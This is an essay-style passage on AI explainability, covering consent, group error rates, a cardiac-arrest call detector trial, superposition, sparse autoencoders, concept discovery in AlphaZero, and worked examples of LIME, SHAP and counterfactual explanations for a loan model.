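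A similar argument concerns informed consent. Human experts cannot state all the criteria by which they reach a diagnosis, yet they can satisfy the legal requirements for consent, so using an opaque system need not violate those requirements either. On this view, a patient needs to know her condition, the effects of the treatments and the risks. Durán and Jongsma propose that a system rank several suitable treatments instead of recommending only one, so that a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering than about living longer can choose accordingly. Explaining the algorithm might not help her choose. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

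One answer to the charge is to defend the double standard. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh hold that in some situations algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people. Scale is one reason to agree. If a bank officer dislikes an accent, her colleagues may not share the prejudice, and an applicant can try another branch. But a single model may decide every application the bank receives, and it will repeat the same mistake each time.

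Adams instead argues that people are less opaque than models because outsiders can examine the social setting of human decisions. That setting explains why bank officers generally refuse applicants with heavy debts, but it does much less to explain why one officer refused an applicant in the morning and accepted a similar one after lunch.

The double-standard argument also overstates how readily people accept one another's explanations. Courts require written reasons and allow appeals. When a loan officer tells an applicant that her debts were too high, a manager can ask why the next applicant with the same debts got a loan. The officer's stated reason may not be what drove the decision, but others can check whether the officer applies it consistently. A bank can run a similar check on a model by changing one fact in an application and running it again, which it cannot do with an officer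 who remembers the first version. The comparison with people is therefore a good reason not to demand perfect explanations from AI, but it gives little support for demanding no explanation at all.

### What an average hides

Suppose that a bank's model is right about 95 per cent of applicants overall but only 70 per cent of those in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, perhaps people who have recently arrived in the country. The accuracy $a$ for everyone else follows from the average:

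$$0.1 \times 0.70 + 0.9 \times a = 0.95, \quad \text{so } a = \frac{0.88}{0.9} \approx 0.978.$$

Among 1,000 applicants, the model makes 50 mistakes. Thirty of them affect the 100 people in the small group, and 20 affect the other 900. A member of the group is therefore more than thirteen times as likely as anyone else to receive a wrong decision, a difference the headline figure does not show.

The 70 per cent figure would give a refused applicant in the group grounds to ask for a second look, and a journalist or regulator could use it against the bank. But she could not tell from it how likely it is that her own refusal was a mistake, because accuracy counts acceptances and refusals together. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in her group would repay a loan and 40 would not, and that the model is wrong about 30 of the 100. If all 30 mistakes are wrongful acceptances, the model refuses only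 ten people and is right about every one. If all 30 are wrongful refusals, it refuses 70 people and is wrong about 43 per cent of them.

If the bank had lent to some people the model rejected and learned whether they repaid, it could publish the error rate for refusals in her group. But she also belongs to other groups, such as people in her trade or with her level of savings, and each would have a different rate. All of these rates would describe groups, so she could not learn from them what produced her own refusal.

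London could answer that the example shows the need for better testing, and he does ask developers to test on data that reflect the diversity of real patients. But testers have to decide which groups to examine. If an application contains 20 facts with yes-or-no answers, there are 9,120 groups that share a particular combination of three answers:

$$\binom{20}{3} \times 2^3 = 1{,}140 \times 8 = 9{,}120.$$

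If the testers used the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, they would expect about 456 of these groups to look unusual by chance, even if the model treated all of them equally well. Many groups would also contain too few people to test. Testers therefore need some idea of which groups to check, and they can get one from an explanation that includes an odd consideration.

### The cardiac-arrest detector

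The apparent performance of the emergency-call algorithm that Robbins cites for its 93 per cent accuracy depends heavily on the measure used. *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, a news summary of a 2019 study by Stig Blomberg and colleagues, gives lower figures. The researchers examined 108,607 calls, of which 918 (0.8 per cent) concerned a cardiac arrest outside hospital.

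| Measure | Algorithm | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cardiac arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Share of alarms that were real (positive predictive value) | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The algorithm recognised about 772 arrests and the dispatchers about 666, but the algorithm also raised about 2,900 false alarms, compared with the dispatchers' 1,300 or so. Since other calls vastly outnumber arrests, the algorithm's overall accuracy was lower, at about 97.2 per cent compared with 98.6 per cent for the dispatchers. A program that never reported a cardiac arrest would have been useless, yet its accuracy would have been higher than both, at 99.2 per cent. The algorithm did substantially better in the cases that matter most, recognising at least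 a hundred arrests that the dispatchers missed.

Blomberg's group then ran the kind of trial that London recommends. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the algorithm's alerts would help dispatchers at the Copenhagen emergency service. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, the algorithm analysed live calls. When it identified a possible arrest, the researchers randomly assigned the call to a group in which the dispatcher saw an alert or a group that followed the normal procedure. The trial covered 5,242 such calls and found no significant difference between the groups in how often dispatchers recognised the arrests that doctors later confirmed.

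The algorithm recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, but its alerts did not measurably improve their recognition of arrests. Dispatchers may have already suspected an arrest in most of the calls that produced an alert, or they may have discounted the alerts because they were usually false. The trial does not show that explanations would have helped, because neither group received any. It also does not resolve the concern that dispatchers might become less attentive when the algorithm gives no alert. The researchers randomised only flagged calls, so they could not compare what happened in the ones the algorithm missed.

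This result supports London's demand for trials in real use and is strong evidence against approving a system on its accuracy alone. It also bears on Robbins's claim that a missed arrest leaves the operator no worse off, which is true only if the machine does not change how she listens. The envelope therefore has to include the operator as well as the software.

### Accuracy and benefit to patients

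Hatherley and colleagues argue for interpretable systems on the grounds that accurate outputs do not guarantee better health. A doctor has to interpret an output, decide whether to follow it and discuss it with the patient, and any of these steps can go wrong. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This is most common among experts in the relevant field, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and users who find the program opaque. A slightly less accurate system that doctors understand might therefore help patients more than a more accurate one that doctors ignore.

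Some doctors may care more about understanding a tool's suggestions than about its accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some users of a system for examining tissue samples wanted it to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. Users in the second group can tolerate a few mistaken suggestions, but they need to understand why the system flagged a particular area.

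They add that designers have reason to build interpretable systems even if doctors' preference for them is only a prejudice, since a tool has no benefit if nobody uses it. This argument is weaker because it would equally justify adding a reassuring but false explanation if that persuaded more doctors to use the tool. Their better argument is that the preference may be justified because understanding a system helps doctors use it well. Researchers can test that claim by showing explanations to clinicians in experiments.

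Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban opaque systems, and London already asks for trials that measure patient outcomes. If such a trial found that patients did better with the interpretable system, London would have good reason to choose it. The two sides disagree mainly about which model to prefer before there are trial results. London would start with the more accurate one, but Hatherley and colleagues deny that greater accuracy justifies that preference.

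Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the European Union's AI Act will require that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it behaves abnormally. A hospital could meet much of this requirement with test results for different kinds of patients and a list of known failures. Overseers will also have to be able to interpret the system's output correctly, and some commentators conclude from this that medical systems will need either interpretable models or post-hoc explanations.

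## Whether learned patterns can be put into human concepts

An overseer can interpret a model's output only in concepts that she has or can learn. If a post-hoc method attributes a loan refusal to "unstable employment", that explanation is accurate only if something in the model corresponds to those words. Semanticisation means attaching human-readable meanings to the patterns a model has learned. A hand-written program hardly needs it, because its author wrote it using concepts people already understand. A lending model's inputs also have names, but the patterns it learns from them may not.

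### Why the parts need not have names

To reduce a network's error on old loans, the computer repeatedly works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have helped, then adjusts them all a little. The network's units, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, end up responding to whatever reduced the error. One unit might respond only to heavy debts. But a unit that mixed debts with postcode and length of employment would reduce the error just as well if other units later cancelled the unwanted parts.

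Mixing can even be an advantage, because a network may have a use for more facts than it has units. Suppose two units have to record three facts about an applicant: heavy debts, a recent job change and a lack of savings. Each fact can have its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

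The network represents an applicant by adding up the directions of the facts that are true of her. The first unit holds the first coordinate of this sum, which is 1 for someone who only has heavy debts and −0.5 for someone who has only changed jobs or only lacks savings. The name "heavy debts" would not explain why this unit falls when an applicant has no savings. The second unit's values for the three facts are 0, 0.87 and −0.87, and it has no natural name either.

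A later part of the network can still recover the three facts. To find out whether an applicant has heavy debts, it can measure how far her record points along $w_1$ and treat a negative reading as zero. This works if one or two of the facts are true of her, though with two, the reading for each true fact is only 0.5. It fails if all three are true, because the directions add up to zero, so the riskiest applicant looks the same as someone with no debts, a steady job and ample savings. The arrangement is useful only if such applicants are rare in the data.

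Researchers call this superposition. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed it in 2022 in small networks trained for the purpose, some of which used the triangular layout. Superposition is a kind of distributed representation, in which each fact involves several units and each unit helps represent several facts. Labelling units one at a time can therefore fail even when every fact the network uses has an ordinary name. In a real network, researchers have to find the directions first, and some may not match anything people have a word for.

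### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell gave an early account of the problem in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. Besides secrecy and a lack of technical training, she identified a form of opacity that comes from how algorithms work at the scale at which people use them. She traced it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason and interpret things by their meaning. One of her examples is a network that reads handwritten digits. A person might look for horizontal bars and closed loops, but the network does not divide the task into parts that people would recognise.

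Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* separates two difficulties that Burrell's account combines. "Access opacity" is limited knowledge of a system's parts and what each part does. It can arise because the company keeps the parts secret, the person lacks the training to understand them, or there are too many of them. "Semantic opacity" means that people cannot give a usable meaning to the information the system stores or the steps it performs on that information. Facchini and Termine argue that a deep network's parameters have only an instrumental meaning, as the values that minimise prediction error.

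Either kind can occur without the other. Every branch of a 10,000-branch decision tree about debts and savings has a clear meaning, but nobody could survey the whole tree. The two-unit network above depends on only six numbers, yet its units don't match any concept we have a name for.

Facchini and Termine also describe "link opacity", which arises when scientists use a model to study something and learn too little from it about the causes, mechanisms or laws involved. The asthma rule in the pneumonia records was easy to read but opaque in this sense, because it left out the intensive care that kept asthmatics alive. Opacity also depends on the user's purpose. According to Facchini and Termine, neuroscientists who study vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built roughly like a brain could perform visual tasks. A molecular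 biologist might find a network and a decision tree equally opaque if neither shows how a mutation leads to a disease.

A rule may also be easy to state and still make no sense to people. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a 2018 law review article by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, distinguishes inscrutable models, which are too complicated to inspect, from nonintuitive ones, which rely on statistical relationships that people cannot make sense of. Suppose a bank's records show that people who fill in the form in capital letters repay less often. The rule "refuse anyone who writes in capitals" is easy to understand, but neither the loan officer nor the applicant can see why capitals should matter. Selbst and Barocas allow that such a surprising relationship can be real. They recommend that developers document how and why they built the model as they did, so that others can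 judge it by more than intuition.

### The claim that the patterns are beyond words

Robbins goes further, claiming in his 2025 article that patterns detected by machine learning "would be inarticulable in human language". His reason is that people cannot state the rules for tasks such as recognising a cat. He also holds that nobody can check whether a translation of such a pattern into words is correct.

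But even if nobody can state a rule in full, people may still be able to name parts of it. A network might, for example, detect ears, whiskers or tails along the way, though whether it does is an empirical question.

A person can check a translation without knowing the language, contrary to what the argument about translation assumes. A traveller who speaks no German can test whether "Wasser" means water by asking for "Wasser" in several cafés. Researchers can similarly test a label for part of a network by using it to predict which new inputs that part will respond to, and how the output will change if they alter it. These tests can show that a label is wrong, and a label that passes many of them deserves some confidence, though it may still omit some of what that part of the network does.

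### Matching units to words

*Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) centres on the first kind of test. The researchers trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, highways and skyscrapers, and it classified about 86 per cent of the validation images correctly. They then studied the 64 units in a layer close to the output. For each unit, they collected the pictures that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum response and those that produced at most 20 per cent. Each picture came with a list of the objects in it. They used concept induction, a method of logical search, to find the term that best separated the two sets, from about two million categories derived from Wikipedia.

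It found labels for 50 of the units, and no picture activated the other 14. The researchers then searched Google Images for new pictures matching each label and ran them through the network. They confirmed 20 labels, and each of those units responded strongly to more than 80 per cent of the new pictures for its label. The labels varied in quality, as the results for four units show.

| Label | Fit to the original pictures (1 is perfect) | New pictures of the label with a strong response | Other new pictures with a strong response |
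|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| Building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The last label fitted the original pictures best but failed completely on new ones. With two million categories available, a search can often find one that fits a set of pictures by chance, so a label needs testing on pictures that weren't used to choose it.

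The "building" label has a different fault. The unit responds to most buildings, but also to most other things. If one picture in ten shows a building, the chance that a strong response really indicates one is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.890}{0.1 \times 0.890 + 0.9 \times 0.723} \approx 0.12.$$

The same calculation gives about 38 per cent for the fireplace unit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the building unit, because the other pictures came from searches for labels that included "skyscraper" and "edifice". Still, a person who inferred "building" from this unit would often be wrong. Dalal and colleagues attribute false alarms like these to distributed representation, and leave patterns across several units to future work. They also had the language model GPT-4 propose labels. People found its concepts easier to understand than those from the logical search, and human-written ones easier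 still. This is evidence of how clear the labels are, but not of whether they fit the units.

Other methods try to connect the labels with what the network does. Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, traces an output back through the network. It illustrates each unit with the pictures in which that unit contributed most to the result, rather than those that activated it most. Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues introduced SemanticLens in 2025. It places each unit's typical pictures in the representation space of a second model, trained on images and text, so that people can search the units by typing a word. Dreyer's team used it to check whether a melanoma classifier relied on the features that dermatologists look for, and to find units that responded to irrelevant cues. The second model's links between words and images are also learned, so its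 errors can carry over into the labels.

### Features spread over many units

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations $a$, the readings of a whole group of units, as a longer list of features $f$, of which only a few are active at once. It then reconstructs the activations from those features:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

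Training chooses the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the loan example, an autoencoder with three features could measure the activations along the three directions. For an applicant who only has heavy debts, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The maximum in the formula turns the negative readings into zeros, leaving one active feature that could reasonably be called "heavy debts".

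The objective still contains no reference to meaning, so researchers label the features afterwards. They collect the passages of text that activate a feature most, and a person or a language model proposes a description. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced an automatic test of such descriptions for single units. A language model uses only the description to predict how strongly the unit will respond to each word of a passage, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real responses. Researchers can also test a feature's causal effect. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought the bridge into answers about other topics. Their autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the features left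 up to 35 per cent unexplained.

Later results were mixed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned different features. In one case, two autoencoders trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their features. A feature found in only one run may still describe something real, but neither run's set of features is likely to be the only correct way to divide up what the model has learned. The same year, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier fitted directly to the activations did better than one that used autoencoder features, especially on requests unlike those in the training data, and the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

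Detecting known concepts is a hard test for sparse autoencoders, whose main attraction is that they might reveal unknown ones. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues, defends them on this ground. Researchers have also used related methods to follow a model's computation from one feature to the next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers traced a route from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to the answer "Austin". They estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

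### Words inside a language model

Language models generate text a word or part of a word at a time, so their vocabulary offers a ready-made list of labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a way to use it. They start from the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in a text, and calculate how a small change there would alter the final layer at that position and later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

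$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation, then converting the result into word scores as the model usually does, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Because of the averaging, the list reflects a general tendency to produce a word rather than its use in one particular text.

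One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the middle layers, although it occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation linked to "spider" with the part linked to "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with each of two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

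This is the sort of check that Robbins thinks impossible. The label "spider" could be tested without first reading the model's internal language, because it implied a prediction about what the swap would do, and the prediction came true. Similar predictions often failed in other cases. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts about its properties, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change.

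The activations linked to words also never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much the activations differ from case to case, but they still affect the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues isolated the model's representation of an intermediate step and divided it into a part linked to words and a much larger remainder. Swapping the word-linked part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the word-linked part later in the network, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 per cent of trials.

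For other tasks the word-linked part hardly mattered. In one experiment the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" showed up in the activations about as often in both tasks, so its presence there was not enough to show that it determined the output.

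In a test of line length, a model continuing a text broke its lines at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters the line already contains. Yet the readout contained almost no number words, and changing the activations linked to numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout and the same change altered the model's answer. So the model could use information without representing it in the form that the method reads, and whether it used that form depended on what it was asked.

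Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the difference to that between brain activity people can describe and activity they don't notice, such as the activity that adjusts their posture. If a bank had a language model read its applications and found the word "debt" in the activations, it would still have to test whether debt led to a refusal by changing that part of the activations and seeing whether the refusal changed.

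The method is also mostly limited to concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. It needs a model that produces words, so it can't be used on an ordinary lending model, which produces a score.

### Concepts that people lacked

The DeepMind program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could nevertheless be predicted from its activations. This is good evidence that a learned system can come to represent things people already have names for. It is weaker evidence that the program uses those representations to choose its moves, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the choice.

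Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for things AlphaZero had learned that people had not. They treated a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations, and searched for concepts that might motivate a plan of several moves. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from its search. They then looked for a direction that involved few units and always scored the preferred line at least as high:

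$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t \leq T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and of an inferior line, respectively. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, and minimising it tends to make most of them zero.

A direction that satisfies these conditions may be useless to a person, so the researchers filtered the candidates. They gave example positions to another AI system that did not have the concept, and kept the concept only if the examples helped that system play such positions better. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To check for novelty, they tested whether a concept contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

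One surviving concept applies to a position in which White's queen and rook are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slower and gives Black time to respond. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but adds that such labels are hard to give without oversimplifying.

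Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then attempted new puzzles. The first grandmaster's score rose from 0 to 42 per cent, the second's from 33 to 58, the third's from 25 to 42 and the fourth's from 38 to 44.

All four grandmasters improved, but the samples were small. A score of 42 per cent could mean five correct answers out of 12, and a rise from 38 to 44 per cent could be a single extra puzzle out of 16. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or getting used to AlphaZero's style. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move. One grandmaster failed to learn one of the concepts.

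Schut and colleagues filtered heavily for teachable concepts, so their success does not suggest that most of what AlphaZero learned is within human reach. The rejected candidates do not prove that most of it is out of reach either, because many may have been accidental directions with no useful content. The pupils were among the best players alive and learned from examples rather than definitions, so they could find some of the moves without having a short description that would help an ordinary player.

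Robbins accepts that an explanation can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. Such an explanation need not match the model perfectly, because researchers test the hypothesis independently of it. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her has no such test, so she needs the explanation itself to be accurate.

### From some names to a whole decision

The question involves three separate claims. The first, that some learned patterns have names, is well supported, and Robbins's claim is false if it covers every pattern. The second is that people can learn names for new patterns. The chess study partly supports this, since experts learned to use some unfamiliar concepts, but the researchers could offer only a rough label for the one they described. The third is that a whole decision can be described using named patterns. An applicant needs this third claim to be true, but it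 does not follow from the other two.

Suppose a lending model gives an applicant a score of 0.71, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5. Researchers have named some of the features behind the score but not others. If the contributions simply add up to a starting value of 0.30, the same score could arise in two ways:

$$0.30 + \underbrace{0.35}_{\text{named}} + \underbrace{0.06}_{\text{unnamed}} = 0.71, \qquad 0.30 + \underbrace{0.15}_{\text{named}} + \underbrace{0.26}_{\text{unnamed}} = 0.71$$

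In the first case, the named features bring the score to 0.65, which is enough for a refusal. In the second, they bring it only to 0.45, so the applicant would have got the loan without the added effect of something nobody can describe. The bank could truthfully mention her debts and her recent job change in both cases, but they would be enough to explain the refusal only in the first.

An explanation can therefore be incomplete and still adequate, provided that the unnamed part could not have changed the result. In a deep network, contributions rarely just add up, because the effect of one feature often depends on others. The bank's developers could remove everything they cannot name and run the application again, though a network may behave oddly with so much missing. Even if the model still refused her, the unnamed part might include a stand-in for her ethnicity that raised the score without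 deciding the outcome. The applicant would then have a sufficient explanation of the refusal, but no assurance that the model had treated her fairly.

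## Whether generated explanations are true to the model

A bank needs an accurate account of what its model did before it can tell an applicant that the named features were enough for a refusal. If the model is opaque, that account has to come from a post-hoc method. Faithfulness is the degree to which the account matches what produced the output. An explanation can be clear and plausible without being very faithful.

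Suppose the lending model gives every application a refusal score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. The developers run four versions of the applicant's file through the model: the original, one with her high debt replaced by an ordinary value, one with her postcode replaced by an ordinary value, and one with both replaced.

| | Ordinary postcode | Her postcode |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary debt** | 0.10 | 0.40 |
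| **High debt** | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Alone, her debt adds 0.20 to the score and her postcode adds 0.30. Together they add 0.70, so the combination adds a further 0.20, which means her debt raises the score more when combined with her postcode. The table fully describes how these two facts affect the score, but the main post-hoc methods summarise it in different ways.

### LIME: a simple model near the case

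Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The program makes many altered copies of a case by removing features at random and runs each copy through the opaque model. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum with only a few terms, and presents those weights as the explanation. In symbols, it looks for

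$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model and $g$ is a candidate from the family $G$ of simple models. Each $z$ is an altered copy of the original case $x$, $z'$ lists the features it retains, $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close $z$ is to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for the complexity of $g$.

With two features there are only four copies. If LIME counts them equally, the best weighted sum gives 0.30 to debt and 0.40 to the postcode, and it predicts 0.75 for the applicant instead of the true 0.80. If LIME excludes the most distant copy, the one with neither factor, it fits the other three exactly and the weights become 0.40 and 0.50, but nothing in the lending model determines which setting is right.

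Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly irregular even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it, and they suggest showing users how well the weighted sum fits. The chosen features can also be unsuitable. If a network classifies sepia photographs as "retro", LIME cannot explain this by listing which patches of the image matter, because the tone covers the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to its random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

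Mittelstadt and colleagues use an example from the researcher Tim Miller to show the limits of giving each feature a single weight. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings thinks it is a bee. If she learns that it has only three wings, she still thinks so, since it could have lost one, but with two wings it may be a fly. She would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. A single weight for wings cannot capture how much they matter to her belief, because that depends on how much the number of wings changes and on how many legs the creature has.

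### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's score for this case and its average score. Let $F$ be the set of features and $v(S)$ the score the model would be expected to give if only the features in $S$ were known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

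$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score when it arrives. The applicant's two features can arrive in two orders, so, taking the scores in the table as the values of $v$:

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30-0.10)+(0.80-0.40)\big] = 0.30$$

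$$\phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.40-0.10)+(0.80-0.30)\big] = 0.40$$

The two values add up to the 0.70 rise. Each includes half of the 0.20 that came from the combination, so a reader who sees only the two values cannot tell that there was a combined effect.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The values must add up to the score, a missing feature must get a value of zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This is a strong argument for the formula, but most models cannot process an input with missing features, so someone still has to decide what score a model "would be expected to give" without a given feature.

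Suppose an application form asks for a postcode and a landlord's name, but the model uses only the postcode. If one landlord owns every home in an applicant's postcode and none elsewhere, learning the landlord's name changes the expected score exactly as much as learning the postcode. Lundberg and Lee's definition therefore splits the credit equally between the two, even though the model doesn't use the landlord's name. In practice, programs often assume that features are independent. The landlord's name then correctly gets no credit, but the program has to score impossible applicants, such as a tenant of that landlord who lives across town.

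### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, a bank tells someone with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for the altered application $x'$ closest to the real one, $x$, that the model would accept:

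$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \leq 0.50$$

The applicant in the loan case would get the loan with either ordinary debt, which would give her a score of 0.40, or an ordinary postcode, which would give her 0.30. Which change is smaller depends on the distance measure $d$, and there is no natural way to compare a sum of money with an address. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what those people can change. They also had legal uses in mind, but a bank that gave only the debt counterfactual would be telling the truth while leaving out the postcode.

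The bank could therefore truthfully tell the applicant that her postcode added more to the score than her debt did, that she would have got the loan with ordinary debt, or that she would have got it with an ordinary postcode. Each statement suggests a different reason for the refusal, but none shows whether the postcode is a stand-in for ethnicity. Finding that out would require studying who lives in each postcode and why the model learned to treat the areas differently. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual describes only what a belief depends on, even when the belief is as foolish as trusting a person because he is a Capricorn.

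### An explanation as a translation

Robbins objects that post-hoc methods like these are like translations from an unknown language, which nobody can check. People need these explanations only because they can't read the model, so an explanation may be extremely poor without their knowing it.

This objection is weaker against claims about a model's behaviour than against claims about its reasoning. The claim that the applicant would have scored 0.30 with an ordinary postcode is a prediction, and the developers can test it by running the altered application, without examining the inside of the model. The objection has more force if the bank says that the model judged her to be unreliable, because rerunning applications would not show that the model contains any such judgement.

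Researchers can also test an explanation method on models whose workings they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for LIME with models that classified book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They limited each model to at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words on average, far more than a method that explained predictions from a single approximation of the whole classifier. The test was easy for one of the two types of model, a weighted sum, because LIME fits explanations of that form. The other type, a decision tree, was a fairer test. But success on models that use so few words is limited evidence of how well LIME explains a network with millions of parameters.

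In another test, LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. When it misclassified a husky as a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the background. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing the explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

For models with no planted rule, researchers can remove the features an explanation cites and see whether the output changes. This works well for a postcode, which the bank can replace with another real one. It is harder with images, because a photograph with grey patches is unlike the training data and may confuse the network whatever the patches cover. Sara Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the model on images without the cited pixels. In their 2019 tests, removing the pixels chosen by several popular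 methods reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones. But retraining produces a different model, so the result shows how informative the pixels are in general, not necessarily how the original model used them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model and so cannot retrain it.

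Researchers with full access can also test these explanations by altering a network's internal parts, as in the experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant". Robbins is therefore wrong that nobody can evaluate them, although the available checks are partial and many explanations have failed them.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

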